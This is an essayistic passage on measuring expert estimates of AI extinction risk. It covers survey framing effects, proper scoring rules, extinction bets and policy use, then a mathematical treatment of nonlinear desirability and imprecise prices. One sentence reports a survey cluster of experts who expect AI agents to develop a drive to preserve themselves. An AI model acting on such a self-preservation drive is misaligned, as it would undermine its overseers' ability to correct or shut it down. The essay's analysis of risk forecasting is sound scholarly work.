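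AI systems now make such forecasts too. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. This is close to what the human experts say. The project also covers smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. People can check those forecasts and may learn something from them about the larger disasters.

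### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues gave their respondents one of three questions at random.

| Event in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is a special case of the first, since losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction. A coherent person cannot give it a higher probability, yet the group asked about it gave higher answers. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But the groups were large (1,321 and 661 people), the difference in means is more than chance would usually produce, and the 2022 survey had found the same pattern. The most likely explanation is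 that describing how a catastrophe might happen makes it seem more probable.

In another question, respondents divided 100% among several possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. The mean for "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, was only 9%. Nearly equivalent questions about timing also got very different answers. In the respondents' combined forecast, the chance that machines can do every task better than humans reaches 50% in 2047, but the chance that they can take over every occupation doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

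The most extreme case is an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. Still, it is hard to believe that every respondent had an exact probability of extinction in mind before anyone asked.

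Some experts objected to the survey's questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. People who share his view may have been less willing to take part, and only 15% of those invited did. Grace and colleagues consider that rate normal for a large expert survey, but nonresponse could still bias the results in either direction.

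### Scoring a single probability

Respondents may also adjust their answers to avoid seeming weird. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled worrying about this in a similar survey in 2020 and expecting respected colleagues to say only 10%, but still gave their honest answer of 65%.

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a score to each combination of forecast and outcome. The rule is proper if people maximise their expected score by reporting their actual probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. A strictly proper rule therefore gives people a reason to be honest. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better.

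Suppose a forecaster's probability for C, the catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, is 0.10. If they report *r*, their expected penalty is

0.10(1 − *r*)² + 0.90*r*² = 0.09 + (*r* − 0.10)².

An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.09, while reporting either 0.20 or 0 has an expected penalty of 0.10. Honesty does best here because the penalty is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. If the penalty were the gap itself, the expected penalty for reporting *r* would be 0.10 + 0.80*r*, and the forecaster would do best to report 0.

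This method works only for people who have one probability and who value uncertain scores at their expectation, so it assumes the linear valuation that is in dispute. A forecaster might instead have probabilities for C that range from 0.01 to 0.10 and choose the report with the best worst case. If the probability is *p*, the expected penalty for reporting *r* is *p*(1 − 2*r*) + *r*². For any report below one half, this penalty is greatest when *p* is 0.10, and the forecaster minimizes it in that case by reporting 0.10. Someone with an exact probability of 0.10 would report the same number, so we cannot distinguish the two forecasters by their scores.

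AI as Normal Technology makes a related point about the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of 0 to an event that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range, which would inflate estimates of extinction risk. A cautious forecaster would also report the higher end under the Brier score, as the calculation above shows. But caution moves the report towards one half, so a forecaster whose range ran from 0.80 to 0.95 would report the lower end.

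### Scoring a range

In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that a scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities cannot be strictly proper if its score is a single real number. Such a rule cannot guarantee that forecasters do best only by reporting their whole range honestly.

The difficulty arises even with one event. Suppose a rule gives exact forecasts their usual Brier penalties, so "exactly 0.10" receives a penalty of 0.81 if C happens and 0.01 if it does not. The rule also needs two penalties for the report "0.05 to 0.20". If they are 0.81 and 0.02, nobody has a reason to report the range, because "exactly 0.10" does at least as well either way. If they are 0.80 and 0.01, people with an exact probability of 0.10 will claim the range, because doing so lowers their expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.089. With any other choice of penalties, either some exact forecast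 does at least as well as the range whatever happens, or somebody with an exact probability gains by claiming a range.

Asking for a buying price and a selling price does not avoid this problem. In one version, a computer draws a price at random between 0 and 1, and the forecaster buys a contract on C if the price is below their buying price and sells one if it is above their selling price. A forecaster who honestly states 0.05 and 0.20 will on average lose 0.271 if C happens and gain 0.479 if it does not. They would do better in both cases by pretending to be precise and stating 0.13 for both prices, which would on average lose them 0.257 if C happens and gain them 0.483 if it does not.

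Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a solution themselves. Their alternative score consists of several numbers compared in order, just as words are alphabetized by their first letters, with later letters used only to break ties. It is strictly proper for forecasters who follow certain decision rules, such as choosing the option with the best worst-case expectation. In 2025 Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet proposed another solution, in which the person who will use the forecast first explains how they will turn a range into one number. That procedure includes an element of chance, which gives the forecaster a reason to report the range truthfully. Both proposals require much more from the forecaster than a survey that collects a single number.

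### Bets on extinction

Scoring a forecast of extinction has the same flaw as betting on it, since nobody would be left to collect. Suppose a forecaster whose probability of extinction is 0.10 cares only about scores they live to receive. If they report *r*, their expected Brier penalty is 0.90*r*², so they should report 0. The price of a contract on extinction would also be close to 0 whatever traders believed, because buyers would have no selfish reason to pay anything and sellers would never have to pay out.

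One solution is for the person who doubts the danger to pay now, and for the person who believes in it to repay a larger sum later if humanity survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

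What does accepting such a bet reveal? Let *p* be the believer's probability of extinction, *i* the annual interest rate after inflation at which they trade present money against future money, and *T* the number of years. If they receive 1 now and owe *R* later, they break even when

(1 − *p*)*R* = (1 + *i*)^*T*.

In this bet *R* is 2 and *T* is about 13. The break-even probability is 50% with no interest, 27% with interest at 3% a year, and 6% with interest at 5%. Accepting the bet shows only that the believer's probability is at least the break-even figure, which depends on an interest rate that nobody else can observe. The problem is worse for smaller risks. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years affects the terms as much as an extra 1.1 percentage points of interest a year, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation in the rates at which people borrow.

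The bet also has practical difficulties. The believer has to spend the money while there is still time to enjoy it, and the doubter has to trust the believer to repay. A believer who can get a cheap bank loan does not need the bet.

The 2022 tournament dealt with the long wait differently, by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts. AI as Normal Technology accepts that this method has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. The method assumes that forecasters have no better way to predict the others' forecasts than to work out the right answer. Now that the tournament's medians are public, participants in a second tournament could repeat them instead.

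### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but nothing sufficiently like AI extinction has ever happened. The second is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers know enough physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no comparable theory covers the development and control of AI. The third is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero, and months of argument changed few minds.

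*AI as Normal Technology* argues that skill at predicting ordinary events may not carry over to predicting an AI catastrophe, so the forecasters with the best records may not give the best estimates of that risk. In a group surveyed for Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction a probability above 10%. The group's median forecasts of AI's 2025 scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. That accuracy is a reason to listen to the group about next year's test results, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right about extinction.

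Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that you cannot tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, and they call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

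That is too strong. The trillion comes from having the two forecasters in the example predict different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both predicted the same events, about 80,000 forecasts would be enough, and only about 800 of these would be for events with probabilities below 1%. A test that used only unlikely events could therefore be fairly short. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, they have probably exaggerated, since accurate 1% forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Such a test still would not show whether skill with rare events in general extends to AI extinction, and this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to answer.

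Their case for keeping the numbers out of policy is also political. Restricting the release of AI models, for example, burdens particular people and companies. A government owes them reasons they could accept, and a forecaster's hunch does not qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions.

If the evidence cannot support an estimate of 10%, it cannot support 0.1% either, so unreliability alone is a reason for a government to assume a wide range, not to treat the risk as negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. Both biases are plausible, but nobody has measured their size, and people whose careers depend on AI also have reasons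 to play down the danger.

### Is it the wrong question?

Yudkowsky dislikes the question "what is your p(doom)?", though his own pessimism did much to popularise it. In 2008 he advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities. More recently he has suggested that people who want to learn how others think about AI should ask them for the smallest policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Unlike a figure such as 10%, the answer would show what someone thinks the danger consists of.

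*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey that comes closer to this approach. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could hold that view whether they put the probability of extinction at 2% or 60%.

Yudkowsky's question also has problems. It does not specify who would carry out the policy, and several policies might each be sufficient, in which case none is necessary. It is also unclear what counts as preventing extinction, since any realistic policy leaves some risk, and asking how much risk would be acceptable means asking for a number again.

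The main argument for numbers is that words hide disagreement. Two people can both call a catastrophe "unlikely" when one means 2% and the other 30%, and they may not notice until they have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Numbers also let us check whether someone's opinions are consistent, as with the three companies and their security breaches.

But numbers can hide disagreement too, since two people who both say "10%" may have different outcomes in mind and very different reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw future AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, while those in the second saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety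 researchers averaged 1.29 for the claim that we can always turn off misbehaving AI, compared with 2.93 for academics. However, the sample included about ten safety researchers at most, and only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. Experts in the first cluster were also less familiar with AI safety research, though the survey cannot show whether reading it would change their minds or whether worried people are more likely to read it.

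Asking forecasters for more numbers would partly answer this objection. They could give separate probabilities for extinction and disempowerment, and say how each would change if companies built superhuman AI soon with present methods or if governments slowed them down. They could give a range where they have no exact opinion. These answers would show more clearly where two people disagree, and a government would most need the comparison between policies.

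## Precise prices that are not linear

The proof that precise prices are linear depends on additivity, so a theory with precise nonlinear prices has to replace it. Miranda and Zaffalon replace both additivity and scaling. They still require a person to accept partial gains and refuse losses, but they let almost any consistent rule determine which other gambles the person must accept, given those already accepted. Under some of these rules, a person can have an exact price for every gamble even though the prices are not an expectation under any probability.

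The Williams–Walley theory measures payoffs in units of utility, each worth as much as the last. Miranda and Zaffalon also change this, measuring payoffs in money or another good, such as petrol or food, so a second million need not be worth as much as the first. The rule of inference therefore has to account for how a person values large and small amounts.

### Closure operators and coherence

If we again treat the accepted gambles as premises, a closure operator κ must satisfy three conditions:

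- Extensiveness: the premises are among the conclusions.
- Monotonicity: adding premises never removes a conclusion.
- Idempotency: drawing conclusions from the conclusions yields nothing new.

Once κ is fixed, a set D of desirable gambles is coherent if it satisfies three axioms.

- K1: D contains every partial gain.
- K2: D contains neither the status quo nor any gamble that never gains and sometimes loses.
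- K3: κ(D) = D, so D already contains everything that follows from it.

K1 is the same as in the linear theory. K2 must now exclude losses explicitly, because the earlier argument for excluding them used additivity. K3 replaces both additivity and scaling. Natural extension also carries over. It adds the partial gains to the set of gambles a person has accepted, then applies κ. If the result contains no gamble that K2 forbids, it is the smallest coherent set that includes everything the person accepted.

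Miranda and Zaffalon also require dominance, which says that anyone who accepts *f* must accept any gamble that pays at least as much as *f* in every state. When additivity was assumed, it guaranteed this, because the better gamble is *f* plus a partial gain. They call the condition very mild, which seems right.

### Four rules compared

Miranda and Zaffalon give four examples of closure operators. The first is the standard linear operator. The second returns sums of gambles but not, in general, multiples. The third returns multiples of single gambles, and anything that dominates such a multiple, but no sums. The fourth returns only gambles that dominate an accepted one.

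In the three states from earlier, AI has caused a catastrophe (C), a smaller disaster (S) or neither (N). Suppose a forecaster has agreed to buy one contract on C for 0.04 and one contract on S for 0.15, and has said nothing else. The table shows which further trades they must accept under each rule.

| Trade | Linear | Sums only | Scaling only | Dominance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one contract on C for 0.03 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
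| Buy a thousand contracts on C for 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buy half a contract on C for 0.02 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Buy one contract on each for 0.19 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Buy half a contract on each for 0.095 | Yes | No | No | No |

The weaker the rule, the more sets of gambles are coherent under it. Every set that is coherent under the linear rule is coherent under the other three, and every set that is coherent under sums only or scaling only is coherent under dominance only. Neither the sums rule nor the scaling rule implies the other. Suppose there are two possible states. Someone who will stake any whole number at even odds on the second state, but never one half, can satisfy the sums rule while violating the scaling rule. Someone who will take either side of an even-odds bet at any stake satisfies the scaling rule but violates the sums rule, because the two sides add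 up to the status quo.

Prices lose much of their structure under these rules. Suppose a person follows only dominance and has accepted only the gamble (−1, 1). Their buying price for it is 0, but their buying price for (−2, 2) is −1, so somebody would have to pay them 1 to take the same bet at twice the stakes. Under the scaling rule, the buying price of two gambles together can be lower than the sum of their separate buying prices, which the linear theory rules out.

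These prices still have some properties of a linear expectation. A gamble's price lies between its worst and best payoffs, and if one gamble pays at least as much as another in every state, its price is at least as high. Adding a sure amount to a gamble adds exactly that amount to its price, a property known as constant additivity.

### When buying and selling prices agree

Without additivity, a person's buying price can exceed their selling price. If dominance is the only requirement, the set of all gambles that gain in at least one state is coherent, however much those gambles lose in other states. Someone who accepts every gamble in this set would buy any gamble for almost its best payoff and then sell it for little more than its worst. Miranda and Zaffalon show that buying prices never exceed selling prices if and only if no two accepted gambles add up to the same loss in every state.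 They restrict their study of prices to sets that meet this condition.

For such sets, they prove that prices are precise if and only if a person who refuses a gamble *f* always accepts ε − *f*, for every positive ε. That is, anyone who turns down one side of a bet would take the other side for any bonus, however small. To see why this makes prices precise, suppose μ is just above the person's buying price for *f*. The person refuses *f* − μ, so they accept μ + ε − *f*, which means they would sell *f* for μ + ε. Since μ can be arbitrarily close to the buying price and ε arbitrarily small, the buying and selling prices are equal.

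Requiring precise prices undermines the most natural motive for nonlinear ones, which is wariness of large stakes. Someone who would buy one contract on C for 0.04 but refuse to buy a thousand for 40 seems to need a theory without scaling. If their prices are precise, however, they must be willing to sell a thousand contracts for 40.01, and so to risk losing 959.99 in a catastrophe to gain 40.01 otherwise. Someone who is merely wary of large stakes would refuse both trades. Their buying and selling prices would move apart as the stakes grew, so their prices would be imprecise.

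To determine which price systems are possible, Miranda and Zaffalon start with any function P that assigns each gamble a number, provided that a gamble that pays at least as much as another in every state never gets a lower number. They form the set of all gambles with a positive value of P, together with the partial gains. This set is coherent under some closure operator with dominance exactly when it contains no gamble that K2 forbids. This condition always holds if P(0) = 0.

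A function can pass this test without being the price list that its own set of gambles generates. For example, let P(*f*) be twice the worst payoff of *f*. Every gamble with a positive value is then a sure gain, so the set contains only partial gains, and the person's buying price for each gamble is its worst payoff. To reproduce itself as a price list, P also needs constant additivity. For the prices to be precise, it needs P(−*f*) = −P(*f*) as well. Under dominance only, these three properties are necessary and sufficient for a function to be a precise prevision.

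Even these weak properties make the price of a one-unit contract look like a probability. A contract on "no catastrophe" pays 1 minus what a contract on "catastrophe" pays, so by constant additivity and the reversal of signs, the two prices add up to 1. Neither price can be negative. So a forecaster who says "10% for a catastrophe, 90% for none" could have linear prices or very nonlinear ones.

We can distinguish linear from nonlinear prices only by varying the stakes or considering at least three states. With two states, any gamble (*x*, *y*) consists of a sure *y* plus *x* − *y* contracts on the first state, so if contract prices scale with the stakes, every price is linear.

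### An exact price that depends on the stakes

Miranda and Zaffalon prove that precise prices need not be linear with an example that has just two states. A person accepts a gamble (*x*, *y*) in any of three cases:

- it is a partial gain;
- *x* is negative and *y* is greater than 1;
- *x* is positive and *y* is greater than −1.

The boundary of this person's accepted gambles is a step, whereas linear prices would make the accepted gambles fill a half-plane. The boundary runs at height 1 to the left of the vertical axis, drops down the axis to −1, and continues at that height to the right. The set of accepted gambles satisfies dominance, since increasing a payoff never moves a gamble out of it. It also passes the test for precision. For example, the person refuses (−3, 1) but accepts the reverse bet (3, −1) with a small bonus added to both payoffs.

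This person's price for the gamble (−2, 1) is 0. Buying it at a price μ leaves them with (−2 − μ, 1 − μ). If μ is slightly below 0, the second payoff is slightly above 1 and they accept. If μ is slightly above 0, it falls below 1 and they refuse. For half of that gamble, (−1, 0.5), the second payoff after purchase exceeds 1 only if μ is below −0.5, so the price is −0.5. If prices were linear, the full gamble would be worth twice as much as its half, or −1.

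In general, the price of (*x*, *y*) is *x* if *x* lies between *y* − 1 and *y* + 1. Otherwise, it is whichever of those limits is nearer to *x*. If the first state is an AI catastrophe, a contract that pays *k* only in that state therefore has a price of *k* or 1, whichever is smaller.

| Contract pays | Price if it pays in a catastrophe | Price if it pays otherwise | Catastrophe price per unit |
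|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

An interviewer who asks about a contract worth 1 would record a risk of 100%, while one who asks about a contract worth 100 would record 1%. Both interviewers would be recording exact prices, and neither would notice anything wrong, because the two prices at any one stake add up to that stake.

Nobody is likely to have prices like these, but the example only needs to show that they satisfy the axioms. Milder prices also satisfy them. Suppose a person values a contract on catastrophe at 0.10 per unit for the first 1,000 units and 0.05 per unit after that, whether they are buying or selling. They price a payout of 1,000 at 100 and a payout of 2,000 at 150, which suggests probabilities of 10% and 7.5%. If we extend these prices to all other two-state gambles by constant additivity, they form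 a precise prevision.

### The Allais preferences

The second kind of nonlinear price keeps scaling but gives up additivity. Miranda and Zaffalon's example is a problem that Maurice Allais posed in 1953. People choose first between *f*₁ and *f*₂, and then between *f*₃ and *f*₄. In Miranda and Zaffalon's version, the payoffs in millions of dollars are as follows:

| Gamble | State 1 (probability 0.89) | State 2 (probability 0.01) | State 3 (probability 0.10) | Price |
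|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| *f*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.96 |
| *f*₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| *f*₄ | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.76 |

People usually prefer the certain million, *f*₁, to *f*₂, but prefer *f*₄ to *f*₃. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. If *u* is the utility function and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires 0.11*u*(1) to exceed 0.10*u*(1.9), and the second requires the opposite.

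The prices in the last column come from the formula

P(*f*) = 0.4 × worst payoff + 0.2 × middle payoff + 0.4 × best payoff.

For *f*₂ this gives 0 + 0.2 + 0.76 = 0.96. The formula ranks *f*₁ above *f*₂ and *f*₄ above *f*₃, as people usually do. It also has the three properties of a precise prevision. P(−*f*) = −P(*f*) because changing the sign swaps the worst and best payoffs, which have equal weights. A pessimist who used weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead would buy a contract on any single state for at most 0.2 and sell it for no less than 0.6. Pessimism of this kind, like wariness of large stakes, creates a gap between the buying and selling prices.

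But the formula makes no use of the probabilities. It prices a contract on each of the three states at 0.4, although one state has a probability of 0.89 and another has a probability of 0.01. Someone with these prices would not care whether they had an 89% or a 1% chance of the same prize. They would value a 1% chance of 1.9 million at 0.76 and an 11% chance of one million at only 0.60. So the example shows that the Allais preferences are compatible with K1 to K3, but it does not explain them, since real people facing Allais's problem do consider the odds. Other theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's, obtain the same preferences from exact probabilities.

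Why can't a precise system that keeps additivity give these preferences? Add up the payoffs of *f*₁ and *f*₄ in each state, and then do the same for *f*₂ and *f*₃. Both pairs pay 1, 1 and 2.9. If prices were additive, it would follow that

P(*f*₁) + P(*f*₄) = P(*f*₂) + P(*f*₃).

The Allais preferences make P(*f*₁) greater than P(*f*₂) and P(*f*₄) greater than P(*f*₃), so the left side must be larger. The argument doesn't use scaling or the probabilities of the states, and it rules out the sums-only operator as well as the linear one. Under Miranda and Zaffalon's formula, the left side is 1.76 and the right side is 1.56, and a trader could exploit the difference.

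The Allais preferences appear only when we compare prices. Miranda and Zaffalon point out that preferring one gamble to another is no longer the same as being willing to swap the second for the first. Someone who holds *f*₃ and swaps it for *f*₄ takes on the gamble *f*₄ − *f*₃, which pays 0, −1 and 0.9. Its price is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.04. They would therefore refuse the swap unless paid at least 0.04, even though they price *f*₄ higher. Swapping *f*₂ for *f*₁ is the reverse trade and has a price of 0.04, so they would accept it. Judged by their swaps, this person favours *f*₁ and *f*₃, so the paradox disappears.

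With nonlinear prices, a government could say that it would pay more for one AI safety programme than for another, yet refuse to swap the second for the first. Linear prices rule this out, because the price of a difference is the difference of the prices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2023), in *Closure Operators, Classifiers and Desirability*, find it too narrow to define preference either by willingness to swap or by comparing prices. The first definition cannot distinguish two choices that involve the same difference in payoffs. The second, if prices are well defined, can never produce circular preferences, which some theories of choice allow. They suggest applying closure operators to pairs of gambles instead.

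### Prices with no probability behind them

Miranda and Zaffalon acknowledge that, under their theory, we cannot in general recover a person's probabilities or utilities from their prices. A low price for a contract on catastrophe might mean that the person thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, or that they care little about the payout, and we cannot tell which from the price. Miranda and Zaffalon see some advantage in this, because prices are observable behaviour, unlike a person's "inner world". But it is a serious loss for a risk number, because people who ask for somebody's p(doom) want to know how likely that person thinks the catastrophe is.

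The credal set can also be empty. In the linear theory, a coherent set of gambles always corresponds to at least one probability whose expectations are never below the person's buying prices. Miranda and Zaffalon show that such a probability still exists whenever sums of accepted gambles are acceptable, but not in general. For precise nonlinear prices it never exists. Suppose some expectation E were at least as high as the price P for every gamble. Then E(−*f*) ≥ P(−*f*), so E(*f*) ≤ P(*f*). E and P would therefore be equal, and P would be linear. In the Allais example, each of the three states would need a probability of at least 0.4, so the total would exceed 1.

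Miranda and Zaffalon do not regard this as a problem. Each price on its own is compatible with some probability, and their theory does not require one probability to fit all the prices at once. That is a fair reply for a theory of trading, but it means that a person could state an exact 10% for catastrophe and exact prices for everything else, and still have no probability distribution that represents their opinion.

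Imprecise prices also become harder to interpret. The committee picture, in which an undecided person accepts whatever every member accepts, fails under the sums-only rule. Suppose a person accepts (−2, 2) and whatever follows from it. They have not accepted (−1, 1), because the rule does not let them halve a bet. But every committee member has complete and coherent opinions, so any member who accepts (−2, 2) must also accept (−1, 1). A member who refused it would have to accept the opposite bet, (1, −1), and two of those plus (−2, 2) add up to the status quo, which would make their opinions incoherent.

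The theory is also static. A gambler might bet 1 on a coin toss, double the stake after every loss and stop after the first win, which would leave them 1 ahead. Under the standard rule, a person who accepts the first bet must accept all the doubled ones. Miranda and Zaffalon reply that such a person may refuse a bet of 1,024, and should in any case judge it as someone who has already lost 1,023. So the set of desirable gambles has to change after every trade, but the theory does not yet specify how.

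It also adopts the standard assumption that a person's trades do not affect the outcome they are betting on. Miranda and Zaffalon say that a theory of real decisions must drop this assumption. The assumption clearly fails for spending on AI safety, which is meant to make a catastrophe less likely.

### Where does the rule come from?

The results now depend on the closure operator, and Miranda and Zaffalon leave open how a person could work out their own. They point to *Nonlinear Desirability as a Linear Classification Problem* (Casanova, Benavoli and Zaffalon, 2021), which starts from a finite list of gambles that a person has accepted or rejected. It checks whether these answers satisfy a given set of axioms by looking for a boundary that separates the accepted gambles from the rejected ones. In machine learning this is a classification problem, like sorting spam from legitimate email. The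 axioms determine what shapes the boundary can have, and it must also leave the gains on the accepted side and the losses on the rejected side.

Suppose a person accepts the bet (15, −1), which gains them 15 if catastrophe happens and loses them 1 if it does not, but rejects (15,000, −1,000). Both bets lie on the same ray from the status quo, so these choices violate scaling, and no straight line through the status quo can separate the two bets. The choices also violate the sums-only rule, because a thousand of the small bets add up to the large one.

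A convex rule, under which anyone who accepts two gambles must accept any weighted average of them, can accommodate both answers. A person who accepts a bet may refuse a larger version but must, in effect, accept a smaller one, because averaging the bet with a tiny gain scales it down. Benavoli and colleagues explain that the rule suits people with limited budgets. If the person also rejects (1.6, −0.1), the convex rule fails too, because this gamble is an average of (15, −1) and a small partial gain. A rule that requires only dominance is still consistent with all three answers.

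Convex rules are older than nonlinear desirability. Casanova Flores (2023), in *Rationality and desirability*, traces them to work by Robert Nau in 1992 and by Renato Pelessoni and Paolo Vicig from 2005 onwards, which has been used to measure financial risk. But a convex rule cannot give precise nonlinear prices. It makes a person's buying price for an equal mixture of two gambles, *f* and *g*, at least the average of their buying prices for the two, and their selling price at most the average of their selling prices. If buying and selling prices agree, the price of the mixture must equal the average. Taking *g* to be the status quo shows that half a gamble has half the price, and additivity follows, since *f* + *g* is twice the mixture. Anyone with precise nonlinear prices therefore accepts some pair of gambles while refusing an average of the two, which a limited budget gives them no reason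 to do.

Classification also lets Casanova and colleagues use feature mappings from machine learning. These turn each gamble into a longer list of numbers, chosen so that a flat boundary in the larger space corresponds to a curved or stepped boundary among the original gambles. Checking whether a person is rational then becomes a linear problem again, even when the payoffs are plain amounts of money.

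This shows whether a person's answers fit a rule, but it does not identify a single rule, because many boundaries separate the same finite set of points. Only answers about bets of very different sizes can narrow them down. A single answer of "10%", at an unspecified stake, fits all four of Miranda and Zaffalon's operators equally well.

Benavoli and colleagues connect the two approaches by proving that any closure operator with dominance corresponds to a family of rankings of gambles. A gamble follows from the accepted ones if, apart from the gains that everybody accepts, every ranking in the family places it at least as high as the accepted gamble it ranks lowest. This restores a kind of committee, with rankings in place of probabilities. Each ranking may contain very little information, though, because those constructed in the proof have only two grades, one for the gambles in a given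 closed set and one for all the others.

They also warn that selling prices are "in general meaningless" in the nonlinear theory, because they can fall below buying prices. They suggest using only closure operators that prevent a person from accepting both a gamble and its opposite minus a small fee, such as convex operators. That would make the prices meaningful, but with convex operators every precise price system would be linear again.

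### Work since the theory appeared

*The Logic Behind Desirable Sets of Things, and Its Filter Representation* (De Cooman, Van Camp and De Bock, 2023) later made the theory more abstract by applying closure operators to "things" of any kind, such as gambles or the propositions a person asserts. Some things are always desirable, some never are, and the closure operator determines which others must be desirable if given things are. The framework can also express the judgement that at least one of several things is desirable, without saying which. For example, a government might believe that at least one of three safety programmes is worth its cost but not know which. However, things in this framework need not have prices, so it doesn't help in choosing between linear and nonlinear prices.

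*Function-coherent gambles* (2025) returns to utility, building on a method called discounted utility that includes linear utility as a special case. It keeps the core requirements of rationality but does not assume that each further unit of a reward is worth as much as the last. It departs less from linearity than the work of Miranda and Zaffalon, whose closure operators need not correspond to any utility function.

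A companion paper, *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics* (Wheeler 2025), gives up additivity too, for a reason unrelated to Allais. When a person plays a gamble repeatedly and reinvests the result, the payoffs multiply rather than add. Suppose each round raises a person's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal probability. The average change is a 5% gain per round. But one good round and one bad round multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a person who keeps playing will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Wheeler replaces addition with an operation on logarithms that preserves the long-run growth rate.

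This gives a clearer reason to reject additivity than either of Miranda and Zaffalon's examples, because it describes a situation where adding payoffs gives the wrong answer. It applies to gambles that a person can repeat, such as investments or perhaps a long series of small AI accidents, but is harder to apply to a catastrophe that could happen only once.

The linear theory remains standard. *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (Miranda, 2025), a lecture on the field's main models, presents precise prices as expectations. It lists the assumption of linear utility, which it calls "not always applicable", among the drawbacks of desirable gambles.

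## Exact probabilities behind nonlinear prices

A forecaster can have an exact probability for every event, maximise expected utility and still give nonlinear prices, because a second million may be worth less to them than the first. Their attitude to money doesn't matter if they report their belief directly, but it does if we infer the belief from bets or, like de Finetti, define it by prices. A firm belief of 10% can then look like 25%, and a forecaster who is sure of the odds can look undecided.

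### Adding up utilities instead of money

Miranda and Zaffalon cover this case with probability-utility pairs. A pair consists of a probability P over the states and a utility function *u*, which measures how much each amount of money is worth to the person. The function must be increasing and take every real value, with *u*(0) = 0. The person accepts all partial gains and every gamble with positive expected utility.

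The matching closure operator first replaces every payoff by its utility. It then forms sums of positive multiples, as in the linear theory, and converts the results back into money. Two accepted gambles *f* and *g* therefore commit the person to

*f* ⊕ *g* = *u*⁻¹(*u*(*f*) + *u*(*g*)),

which is the ordinary sum only if utility is proportional to money.

Suppose a person's utility is the square of a gain, or minus the square of a loss. If outcomes are combined by adding their utilities, gains of 3 and 4 combine into a gain of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. With three equally likely states, this person accepts (−5, 4, 3.1), because −25 + 16 + 9.61 is positive, and also accepts (−1, −1, 1.5). But they refuse the ordinary sum, (−6, 3, 4.6), because −36 + 9 + 21.16 is negative. Accepting the first two gambles instead commits them to the gamble formed by adding utilities in each state, which is roughly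 (−5.10, 3.87, 3.44).

So additivity fails for money but holds for utility. It holds for utility because of how decision theorists usually measure it. *What is risk aversion* describes the method. If a person is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability 3/4 and C otherwise, then B lies three quarters of the way from C to A on their utility scale. Utilities constructed this way have to be linear in the probabilities of the prizes.

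### Exact prices that misstate the belief

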